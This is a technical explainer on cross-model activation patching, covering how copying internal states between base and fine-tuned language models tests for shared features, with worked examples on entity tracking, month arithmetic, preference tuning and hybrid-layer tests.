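# Cross-Model Activation Patching: Copying Internal States Between Neural Networks to Test for Shared Features

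## Activation patching, features and universality

Cross-model activation patching compares the internal workings of neural networks. A researcher runs one network, the donor model, on an input and records part of its internal state. The researcher then runs a second network, the recipient model, overwrites the corresponding part of its state with the recording, and measures how the output changes. If the recipient still produces sensible answers, and especially if they move towards the donor's, the two networks probably encode something in a similar way at that point. The method helps researchers study the old question of whether separately trained models learn the same things.

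Cross-model activation patching belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of machine learning research that tries to trace a network's behaviour to particular internal components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and its abbreviation, CMAP. The underlying operation, activation patching, is older and began as a way of studying a single model. Its terms have carried over inconsistently. Various papers call the donor the source, the sender or the base, while in some of the single-model literature "base" means the run that receives the activation.

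### The parts of a transformer

Most of the language-model experiments use transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains a common test subject, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

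stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between words by scoring how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and copying over a weighted mix of what those positions contain. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

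An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes, from the value of a single neuron to the whole residual stream. Because the layers only add to the stream, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the stream and the output as a sum of components, and a researcher can swap one component while leaving the rest unchanged. The residual stream entering a chosen layer is the upstream state for that layer, and the layers from there to the output make up the late stack. Any information about the prompt that the late stack uses must be in the upstream state, at some token position.

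### Patching within one model

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the technique with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment needs three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and favours "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt and favours "Rome". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the MLP output of layer 5 at the last token of the landmark's name, with its saved value from the clean run. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and position of interest and plots where the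 effect is large.

In symbols, let M be the model, x the prompt of the patched run, x′ the other prompt and h the activation at the chosen location. The patched run computes

M(x; h ← h(x′))

which is M's output on x when h has the value it took on x′. Everything before the chosen location still comes from x, and everything after it responds to the mixture.

A good patching experiment predicts the specific wrong answer that the patch should cause. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls patching an interchange intervention and gives the example of a network that adds three digits. To test whether one internal location holds the sum of the first two, an experimenter can run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace that location's activation with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the location does hold that sum, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3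 = 12. Random damage would be unlikely to produce 12, and much less likely to produce the predicted sum for every pair of inputs.

What a patch can detect depends on the choice of the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda vary the Colosseum example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the landmark, patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the attribute that the model has to recall. The patch can't detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt, swapping the landmark and adding random noise to its tokens, in a factual-recall task on GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal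 use, and this concern is stronger for an activation copied from a different network.

Recent work adds controls for this kind of confusion. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studies multilingual generation by patching a single vector at the last token of the prompt, where the template guarantees both prompts have the same token. It compares three vectors: the activation from the same question in a better-resourced language (matched), the activation from a different question (shuffled), and the average activation over all questions. If the shuffled vector works as well as the matched one, it has supplied general information, such as the output language, and nothing specific to the question.

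Patching can test whether activations are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. Researchers test sufficiency by copying activations from a successful run into a failed one. If this restores the behaviour, the copied activations are sufficient, given the rest of the failed run. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) does this with questions that a model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, copying the English states into the failed run at the same layer. Researchers can also copy activations from the failed run into the successful one, where a drop in performance shows that the original activations were necessary.

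Restoring a component and breaking it can give different results, as a simple example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In their example, component C produces the answer only if A and B both supply it with correct information. Restoring A alone does nothing, since B is still wrong, whereas breaking A alone ruins the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and breaking A has no effect because B still supplies the information. Real transformers contain backup heads that behave like the second case. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a breaking experiment would have measured less than a third of the component's real effect.

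### Patching between two models

In the single-model experiment the network stays fixed and the prompt varies. With two models the prompt can stay fixed while the network varies. Let D be the donor and R the recipient. The patched run is now

R(x; h_R ← h_D(x))

where h_D(x) is the donor's activation on the same input x. A single-model patch traces the difference between two prompts, and by the same reasoning this one traces the difference between two models on one prompt. Both models may rely on a component equally, and then exchanging it will change nothing.

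Patching between models also makes it informative to replace the entire state at a layer, at every position, because the recipient's later layers, with their own weights, have to process a state that the donor's early layers produced. Within a single model, the same patch would reproduce the other run from that layer on, so the output is known in advance. When the two models use different coordinates, the researcher first passes the donor's activation h_D(x) through a fitted alignment map A and patches in A(h_D(x)).

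All of this concerns replacement, which deletes whatever the recipient had computed at that location. A gentler intervention adds a vector v to the recipient's own state:

R(x; h_R ← h_R(x) + αv)

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The recipient keeps its own information about the prompt, and v only shifts its state in one direction. Addition can therefore work when the donor and the recipient share very little beyond that direction, while full replacement works only if the donor's state contains everything the recipient's later layers need from that location, in a form they can use. A researcher can also replace only the state's component along a chosen direction, though *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected output through a direction that the model does not itself rely on.

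The usual summary of a replacement experiment is the recovery score, the share of the performance gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

If the recipient alone answers 60% of the questions correctly, the donor 80% and the patched recipient 75%, recovery is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it brought the recipient up to the donor's level. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Zhang and Nanda use the same fraction within one model, replacing the recipient with the corrupted run and the donor with the clean run. They measure performance by the logit difference (the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome").

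The recovery score is unreliable when its denominator is small. Llama-7B and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna-7B scored 0.66 and 0.67 on the 500 test questions that Prakash and colleagues used. The gap is five questions, so five more correct answers would move the recovery score from 0 to 1. The measure of performance can also mislead. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted one, a patch that only damaged the model, making it equally likely to output either city, would bring the difference to 0 and give a recovery score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to probabilities for exploratory work, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They advise computing several measures and checking the individual logits.

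### Features and the claim that models share them

"Feature" has no settled definition. In this literature it usually means a property of the input that a network represents internally and that its later layers can use, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A common working assumption is that a network represents a feature as a direction, a fixed vector v in activation space, and that projecting an activation onto v gives the feature's strength. Single neurons are poor units for describing features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties.

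A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour a certain way. The simplest way to compute one is to take the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average on prompts that do not. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues, for example, construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role.

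Steering vectors and probes both require the researcher to pick the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually many more than the activation has entries, and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

with b a constant vector and nearly all of the coefficients a equal to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers then label a direction by looking at the inputs that switch it on, and many turn out to have a recognisable theme. The labels remain interpretations, and the dictionary reflects the training settings of the autoencoder as well as the model underneath.

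Universality is the claim that different models learn the same features. The weak form says that they share many features, and the strong form says that they share all of them. A single feature that the donor has and the recipient lacks would refute the strong form. The weak form could still be true despite many such cases, so it is hard to test unless someone specifies how many shared features count as "many". Neither form requires two models to store a feature in the same place or along the same direction. Early evidence was mixed. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence step by step, on three small tasks. It found that the similarity of their internal representations clustered by architecture, so training on the same task was not enough to make the representations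 alike.

### Similar geometry, different coordinates

That comparison relied on similarity scores, which researchers can compute without intervening on either network. The most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Give both models the same n inputs, and for each model work out how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. This yields two n × n tables, and CKA measures how well the tables agree. If the rows of X and Y hold the two models' activations, with the average of each column subtracted, the linear version is

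CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because it depends only on relations between inputs, it stays the same if someone rotates all of one model's activations or multiplies them by a constant. Kornblith and colleagues wanted that property, since the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary and a score that changed with it would be useless for comparing networks.

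Because of the same property, a high score does not show that one model can use the other's activations. Suppose two models have two neurons each. The donor's first neuron signals French text and its second signals plural nouns, while the recipient's neurons have the opposite roles. CKA is exactly 1, but if the donor's activations are copied across, the recipient's later layers will treat every plural noun as French. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, make the same point about trained image networks, whose later layers do not work with arbitrary rotations of their input. They also found that a lower score does not rule out usable activations. They joined a network to itself through a linear layer, then trained that layer to lower the CKA at the join while preserving accuracy. The score fell below 0.7 with accuracy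 essentially unchanged, whereas the average between separately trained ResNet image networks, after mapping one onto the other, was 0.92. A CKA score also applies only to the inputs in the sample, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. Correlation between two models' activations is therefore a reason to try a transfer, but does not replace running it.

Whether a raw copy can work depends mostly on where the two models came from. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays fairly close to them, so a given entry of its residual stream tends to keep its meaning. Prakash and colleagues remark that their fine-tuned models could have drifted into entirely different subspaces, but in practice the activations remained compatible enough to copy directly. Two models that start from different random weights lack this shared origin. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020)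 notes that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence. The same is largely true of a transformer's residual stream, because one can rotate the stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing what the model computes, apart from some details of normalisation.

Csiszárik and colleagues copied activations unchanged between small image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starts. They compared the resulting output with the recipient's own using cross-entropy, a measure of error. Averaged over layers, the error was 6.99 for one architecture and 4.69 for another. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would have given 2.30. Independently trained models, unlike related ones, do not share coordinates, so a failed raw copy between them is no evidence that their features differ. Any test of universality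 has to begin by fitting a map between their activations.

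## Copying activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new data. Because the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, researchers can copy activations between the two without an alignment map. Rotating the residual stream would not reduce the error on the new data, so training does not push the model to change those coordinates.

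Many fine-tuned models stay close to their base by design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way of fine-tuning, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA fine-tuning freezes a weight matrix and adds a correction to it, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The number of columns in B is the rank, which can be as low as 1, in which case the correction can only push the matrix's output along a single direction. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so the shared starting point makes compatible activations likely but not certain. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, whose representations had apparently drifted from the base model's. Replacing their activations with the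 base model's did damage even along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash and colleagues developed cross-model activation patching to explain why Llama-7B became better at keeping track of objects in boxes after it was fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt in their test lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks about one of them. It might begin with "The apple is in Box F", then place a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, and end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The box labels are random letters, and the objects don't move between boxes. Each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding the question's wording earlier in the prompt and copying the next word.

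The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. The researchers trained the third version, FLoat-7B, themselves, using Goat's arithmetic data without LoRA.

The researchers used path patching to find which attention heads Llama-7B uses for the task. Path patching is a variant of activation patching that changes what one component receives from another and leaves other connections alone. For each prompt, they made a noise version with random objects, labels and question. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell when a single connection carried the activation from the noise version. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, looked for the heads that feed those, and continued backwards. This search found 90 heads, and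 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed less than 1%. Interpretability researchers call such a set of components, with the connections between them, a circuit.

The 72 heads form four groups that pass information along the prompt. Five Structure Reader heads at the first "F", in the list, gather information about that part of the sentence. Twenty Position Detector heads at the second "F", in the question, use this information to find the right object's position in the list. Seven Position Transmitter heads carry the position to the last token, where 40 Value Fetcher heads use it to attend to the word "apple" and copy its identity into the residual stream, from which the model predicts the next word.

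The evidence for these roles comes from patches within one model, each with a predicted answer. Suppose one prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third box, while another lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first. The researchers copy the outputs of one group of heads from the first prompt into the second. If those heads carry the object's identity, the model should answer "computer". If they carry only its position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the second list. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object's identity, while most of the Position Detectors (14 of 20) and Position Transmitters (5 of 7) carried its position. The Structure Readers had no clear effect in these tests, so Prakash and colleagues named them after the words they attend to. The same heads played the same roles in all three fine-tuned models.

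Next, they checked how much of each model's performance the Llama circuit could explain. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average value, kept all the MLP layers, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
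| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, so the circuit matters in all four models. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. But Goat's faithfulness of 0.89 partly reflects what Llama could already do, since Llama scores 0.66 on the task without fine-tuning. Goat scores 0.16 higher than Llama, and the original circuit accounts for 0.07 of that gain, less than half.

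The rest depends on other heads. The researchers repeated the whole search in Goat and found a circuit of 175 heads, which they describe as approximately a superset of Llama's. It contains 54 of the original 72 heads, including only 27 of the 40 Value Fetchers. When they ran this larger circuit inside Llama, again averaging out all other heads, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. This closed about two thirds of the gap to Goat with no new training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama's heads make the correct answer less likely.

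### Copying the circuit's outputs into the base model

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to find out which step of the mechanism had improved. They ran Goat, the donor, and Llama, the recipient, on the same prompt and copied the outputs of Goat's heads into the same heads of Llama, one group at a time. They chose the heads from Goat's larger circuit, including 56 Value Fetchers and 15 Position Transmitters. They then repeated the experiment with FLoat as the donor. Copying the Value Fetchers alone brought Llama up to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model, a recovery score of about 1. Copying the Position Transmitters also improved accuracy substantially.

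The Value Fetcher result shows that Goat and Llama encode their answers in a similar way, which is a real finding because fine-tuning could have changed the encoding. But it gives very little evidence about whether they find the answer by the same method. The Value Fetcher heads attend to the answer and write it into the residual stream at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. By that point Goat has already found the right box and looked up what is in it, so Llama only has to turn the result into a word. If the two models encode the identity of an object similarly enough, Llama will give Goat's answer however Goat arrived at it.

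Prakash and colleagues also infer that the fine-tuned Value Fetchers have an "enhanced representation" of the correct object. The patch would give the same result if Goat's heads represented objects no better than Llama's but attended to the right one more often. Goat's heads might also write a stronger signal, which would help to outweigh Llama's heads that favour wrong answers.

The Position Transmitter result is more informative about shared features, even though the gain is smaller. These heads carry the object's position rather than the answer itself, so accuracy rises only if Llama's own Value Fetchers read the position from Goat, attend to the object there and copy it. Llama can therefore use an intermediate result from Goat in its own computation. However, the donor and the recipient see the same prompt in CMAP, so the correct position always corresponds to the correct answer. A stricter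 test would take the position from a different prompt and check whether Llama names the object at that place in its own list, as in the single-model experiments.

The FLoat experiment rules out the explanation that copied activations work only because LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, as it did in Goat. All of FLoat's weights were free to change, and its activations still worked in Llama. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that these results cover only one task and one family of models.

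### Whole layers and token positions

Mapping a circuit takes a lot of work, and a simpler approach is to copy the state of an entire layer and see which layer has the largest effect. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried this with Llama-3.2-1B as the recipient and its instruction-tuned version as the donor. The data were 80 prompts, each with one response that human raters preferred, y⁺, and one that they rejected, y⁻. The experiment measured the preference margin:

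log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The margin grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's state into the base model raised the margin, most strongly around layer 8 of 16 and only a little in the early and late layers. Copying in the opposite direction changed very little. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a narrow band of middle layers.

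A small effect from late patches is hard to reconcile with whole-layer replacement. A full patch at the last layer gives the recipient the donor's finished state, so the recipient's margin should end up close to the donor's. The two models may already have had similar margins, or the patch may have replaced only part of the residual stream. If their margins were similar, the peak at layer 8 comes from mixing the two models and doesn't appear in either one alone.

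The supporting analyses are inconclusive. Chaudhury fitted a regression to predict the gain on each prompt from the distance between the two models' activations. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger distances went with smaller gains. In another test, four components of the donor's state reproduced the full effect, but the paper gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another. The controls (random noise and the recipient's own activations) had almost no effect. A shuffled control, using the tuned model's state from an unrelated prompt, would be more informative.

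*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a clearer example of the effects of mixing because it reports scores for both original models as well as the hybrids. The experiment compares base models with versions that have had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. It copies activations in both directions at 12 layers, patching different parts of the prompt separately. For the open model OLMo 2, the base version scored −0.12 on the paper's measure and the tuned version −0.50. Copying the tuned model's states into the base model at the tokens of the text under discussion made little difference at any layer, with scores between −0.17 and −0.05. Copying them at the tokens after the text moved the base model's score to −0.50 at layer 12 and −0.59 at layer 14. The reverse patch at layer 14 moved the tuned model's score from −0.50 to −0.02.

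So in OLMo 2, exchanging the two versions' states for the text itself had almost no effect. From layer 14 onward, the difference between the versions was in the tokens after the text, while in lower layers the instruction tokens also contributed. A whole-layer patch would have missed this because it replaces every position at once. In Apertus, another open model, patching in tuned states from after the text moved the base version's score to −0.48 at layer 12, although the tuned version itself scored only −0.04. Without the scores of both original models, someone might conclude from the change in the base model that the patch had transferred the tuned behaviour very successfully, when the hybrid actually behaved like neither model.

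Position also matters for behaviour that develops over a long answer. As a transformer generates text, its attention heads use stored vectors from every earlier token, called the key-value cache, or KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), the researchers give the base model the cache that a fine-tuned model produced while processing the prompt, and the base model then generates the answer with its own weights. For the conventions and dispositions they studied, this was enough to produce the fine-tuned behaviour. Capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation as well. The box experiment can't show this difference because its answer is a single word, and the donor finishes its part of the computation before the recipient produces anything.

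### Copying a few directions

A layer's state contains much more than any one behaviour uses, so researchers can patch only particular directions. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used such a patch to test an explanation of why fine-tuning works. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. The model treats June as 6, adds 4 and converts the sum into a month. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3%. LoRA fine-tuning on the questions with sums up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9%.

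Earlier work had found that the model represents these numbers with Fourier features, which place each number on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With T = 10, for example, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 all share one point. The base model's activations are scattered around these ideal points, and fine-tuning clusters them more tightly. The cleaner circles may explain why the addition becomes more accurate. Todd and colleagues supported this explanation by training a second LoRA model only to clean up the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add. It reached 73.3% accuracy without any feedback on its answers.

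Todd and colleagues tested whether cleaner circles were enough to produce the gain by copying the circle coordinates, 14 numbers in all, from each fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 18 of the last token. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random set of directions of the same size did about as well.

They then let the models' activations determine which directions to copy. For every prompt, they subtracted the base model's state from the fine-tuned model's, and they found the k directions along which the two differed most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, and with h_D and h_R as the donor's and the recipient's states, the patch is

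h_R ← VVᵀh_D + (I − VVᵀ)h_R

The first term is the donor's state in the chosen directions, and the second is the recipient's state in all other directions. The table shows the base model's accuracy after the patch.

| Directions copied | From the ordinary LoRA model | From the circle-trained model | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
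| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Donor's own accuracy | 71.9% | 73.3% | – |

So a small part of the state carries nearly all of the improvement, but it is a different part from the one in the explanation. To see what the top 16 directions contain, Todd and colleagues replaced the donor's values in them with averages over groups of prompts. When they averaged over all prompts with the same sum, the base model still reached 60.5% with the circle-trained donor. When they averaged over prompts that added the same number of months, it fell to 22.2%, worse than with no patch. The directions therefore mostly carry the sum, which the donor computes and the base model turns into a month.

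This also suggests why the first patch failed. The copied circles represent the two numbers to be added, and previous work had located the addition at around layer 18, so cleaner inputs may arrive too late to help. Todd and colleagues conclude more broadly that fine-tuning has useful effects outside the representation it targets. They chose and tested the directions on the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well those directions would work on new questions.

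A second task, in which the model has to start a new line when the text reaches a fixed width, gave a similar result. The base model missed by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the error to 4.6, and training only the internal representation of the character count cut it to 7.3. Copying that representation from either fine-tuned model into the base model reduced the error only to 12.9.

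The difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or invented facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data, whatever the prompt. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only prompt the models.

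They then used a cross-model patch to check that the difference affects behaviour, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's along the direction of the average difference. The patch made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, which is a sign of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and the broad fine-tuning used to produce chat models left little or none. Narrowly fine-tuned models are therefore unusually easy to compare with their base models, and a method that works on them may not work on an ordinary chat model.

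### Where a difference takes effect

That caution applies to an exploratory experiment, posted on a research forum, with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice. Here the original model is the donor and the fine-tuned model is the recipient, so a successful patch removes a behaviour. The experimenter divided the network into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of the MLP layers) and tested 200 of them individually on multiple-choice medical questions. The search then added the most promising units to the patch one at a time, rejecting any that lowered the model's scores on science questions too much. It stopped at 17 attention heads, all between layers 12 and 19.

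Another language model judged the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written them. The original model gave 30 safe answers, the fine-tuned model 3 and the patched model 27, for a recovery score of 0.89. Much simpler methods also helped. Removing a single direction from the activations produced 10 safe answers, and putting three safe example answers in the prompt produced 23. The prompt still left nine unsafe answers, compared with one for the patch.

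In the same experiment, an internal score overstated how much of the behaviour had transferred. Adding the "bad advice" direction to the original model reduced its preference for safe multiple-choice answers from +25.1 logits to −0.2, which suggested a complete transfer. But the model still gave safe written answers to 9 of 15 questions, compared with 14 before the change and 12 when the experimenter added a random direction of the same size. The experimenter did not try copying the fine-tuned model's heads into the original, so it is unclear whether that would transfer the behaviour. The results come from a single run for each model, with a language model as the judge. A similar patch on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the experimenter loosened the limit on changes to the science score.

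According to the experimenter's description, fine-tuning changed only weights in the MLP layers. If that is right, the 17 heads had identical weights in both models, and their outputs differed only because they received different inputs. Copying their outputs blocks the bad advice on its way through the network, but the change that caused it would be in the MLP layers, not in the heads.

The month experiment makes the same point with less uncertainty, because Todd and colleagues chose where to make the change. Their ordinary LoRA correction is in the MLP of layer 3, and the circle-trained one is in layer 4. Yet a patch at layer 18 recovers almost all of the improvement, because the effects of the early change have reached the last token by then. Similarly, Goat's Value Fetchers may produce better output partly because they receive better information from earlier heads. *Weight Patching* (2026)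 explains that activation patching locates where information becomes causally effective during a run. To find where fine-tuning made the change, researchers have to exchange the weights themselves.

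## Swapping later layers and weights between related models

The simplest way to exchange weights is to swap a whole block of layers. For example, a researcher can run a base model up to layer 19, then pass its residual stream to a fine-tuned version, which runs the remaining layers. This is a cross-model patch of the entire state, with the base model as the donor. It is equivalent to running a hybrid network with the base model's early layers and the fine-tuned model's late layers.

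If a fine-tuned model's late layers produce its new behaviour, hybrids like this can show whether those layers can do so from any similar state or need signals that only the retrained early layers supply. Tests inside one model leave this question open.

### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these cases by comparing a base model with a descendant, meaning a model that someone has trained further from it. The test combines the upstream state U of either model with the late stack L of either model, which gives two intact models and two hybrids. To choose what to measure, Zhou has both models continue the same prompt, each taking its most probable next token, until they disagree. The score for each combination is then

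Y(U, L) = logit of the descendant's token − logit of the base model's token

Swapping the base model's late stack for the descendant's changes this score by an amount that may depend on the state the late stack receives:

effect after base state = Y(U_base, L_desc) − Y(U_base, L_base)

effect after descendant state = Y(U_desc, L_desc) − Y(U_desc, L_base)

interaction = effect after descendant state − effect after base state

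An interaction near zero means the late change works about equally well on either state. A positive interaction means it works better on the state from its own model's early layers.

Zhou applied the test to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts and a boundary at about 60% of the network's depth. Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned model's raised the score by an average of 0.759 logits when the layers received the base model's state, and by 2.439 logits when they received the instruction-tuned model's state. The interaction is the difference, +1.680 logits, so the swap has only about 31% as much effect from the base model's state. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from +1.25 logits for Llama-3.1-8B to +2.53 for Mistral-7B.

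Replacing the late stack changed the most probable token in 48.6% of cases when the stack received the base model's state and 52.9% when it received the descendant's. With the descendant's state, nearly all of these changes were to the descendant's token, which ranked first in 51.3% of cases. With the base model's state, the descendant's token ranked first in only 22.3% of cases, and in about a quarter of cases the hybrid's most probable token was one that neither original model ranked first.

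The interaction does not show which half depends on the other, because rearranging its terms gives the same number for how much larger the early change's effect is when the descendant's late layers follow it. A positive result can be described equally well as the late layers depending on the new early layers or the early layers depending on the new late layers.

Damage from mixing the models could also produce a positive interaction. Suppose the damage left both hybrids favoring neither token. Their scores would be 0, and the interaction would equal how strongly the descendant favors its token minus how strongly the base model favors its own. The interaction would then be positive whenever the descendant was more confident than its base. In the control that comes closest to testing this, Zhou used signed permutations, which scramble a vector's entries but keep its length, and the effect reached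 31% of its original magnitude. Damage may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

Other checks rule out simpler errors. Patching a model's state back into the same model reproduced its logits exactly. Fitting a rotation between the two models' activations on half of the prompts barely changed the interaction on the other half (+1.609 before, +1.615 after), so rotated coordinates do not explain the interaction. The interaction was also positive in every family at every boundary from 40% of the depth to the last layer. However, its size depends on the choice of token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was only 56% as large as at the token where the two models first diverge, so the headline figure overstates the effect elsewhere.

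### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou then compared seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 prompts, always with the boundary at layer 19 of 32. Three of them are successive training stages of one model, Tulu. The first is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the second is after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third is after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

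| Descendant | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu SFT | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu Final | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

A larger late change does not always rely more heavily on the early layers that developed with it. In OpenMath2, a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers moved the score on maths prompts by +3.43 logits when given the base model's state and by +3.28 when given its own, and the interval for the interaction includes zero. The base model's early layers, which never had the maths fine-tuning, already supply what OpenMath2's late layers need to favour its chosen token.

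Zhou scored one token at a time and did not let the hybrids write out solutions, so this result does not show that the hybrid can do mathematics. A separate experiment shows that a single token can affect accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Zhou made Meta Instruct use either its own token or the base model's where the two models first substantively disagreed, then let it continue normally. It solved 74.9% of the problems with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's.

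Further training does not always create a dependence either. Zhou continued training Llama-3.1-8B on code and, separately, on biomedical text. Both versions became almost 5% better at predicting their new material, yet their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018. The biomedical version reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts, so an interaction that is near zero on one set of prompts can be much larger on another.

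The seven descendants share a base model, so architecture can't explain the spread. But they differ in their data, their training methods and the size of their weight changes, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

### The same answers from different cues

Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on the same problems and answers, with the same number of updates and LoRA settings, and varied only how the prompt specified the answer format. Each problem appeared with four formats: plain text, the common data formats JSON and XML, and the answer spelled backwards. In the familiar version, an ordinary instruction named the format. In the novel version, the prompt used a made-up code such as "DAX", and the model had to learn which format the code meant.

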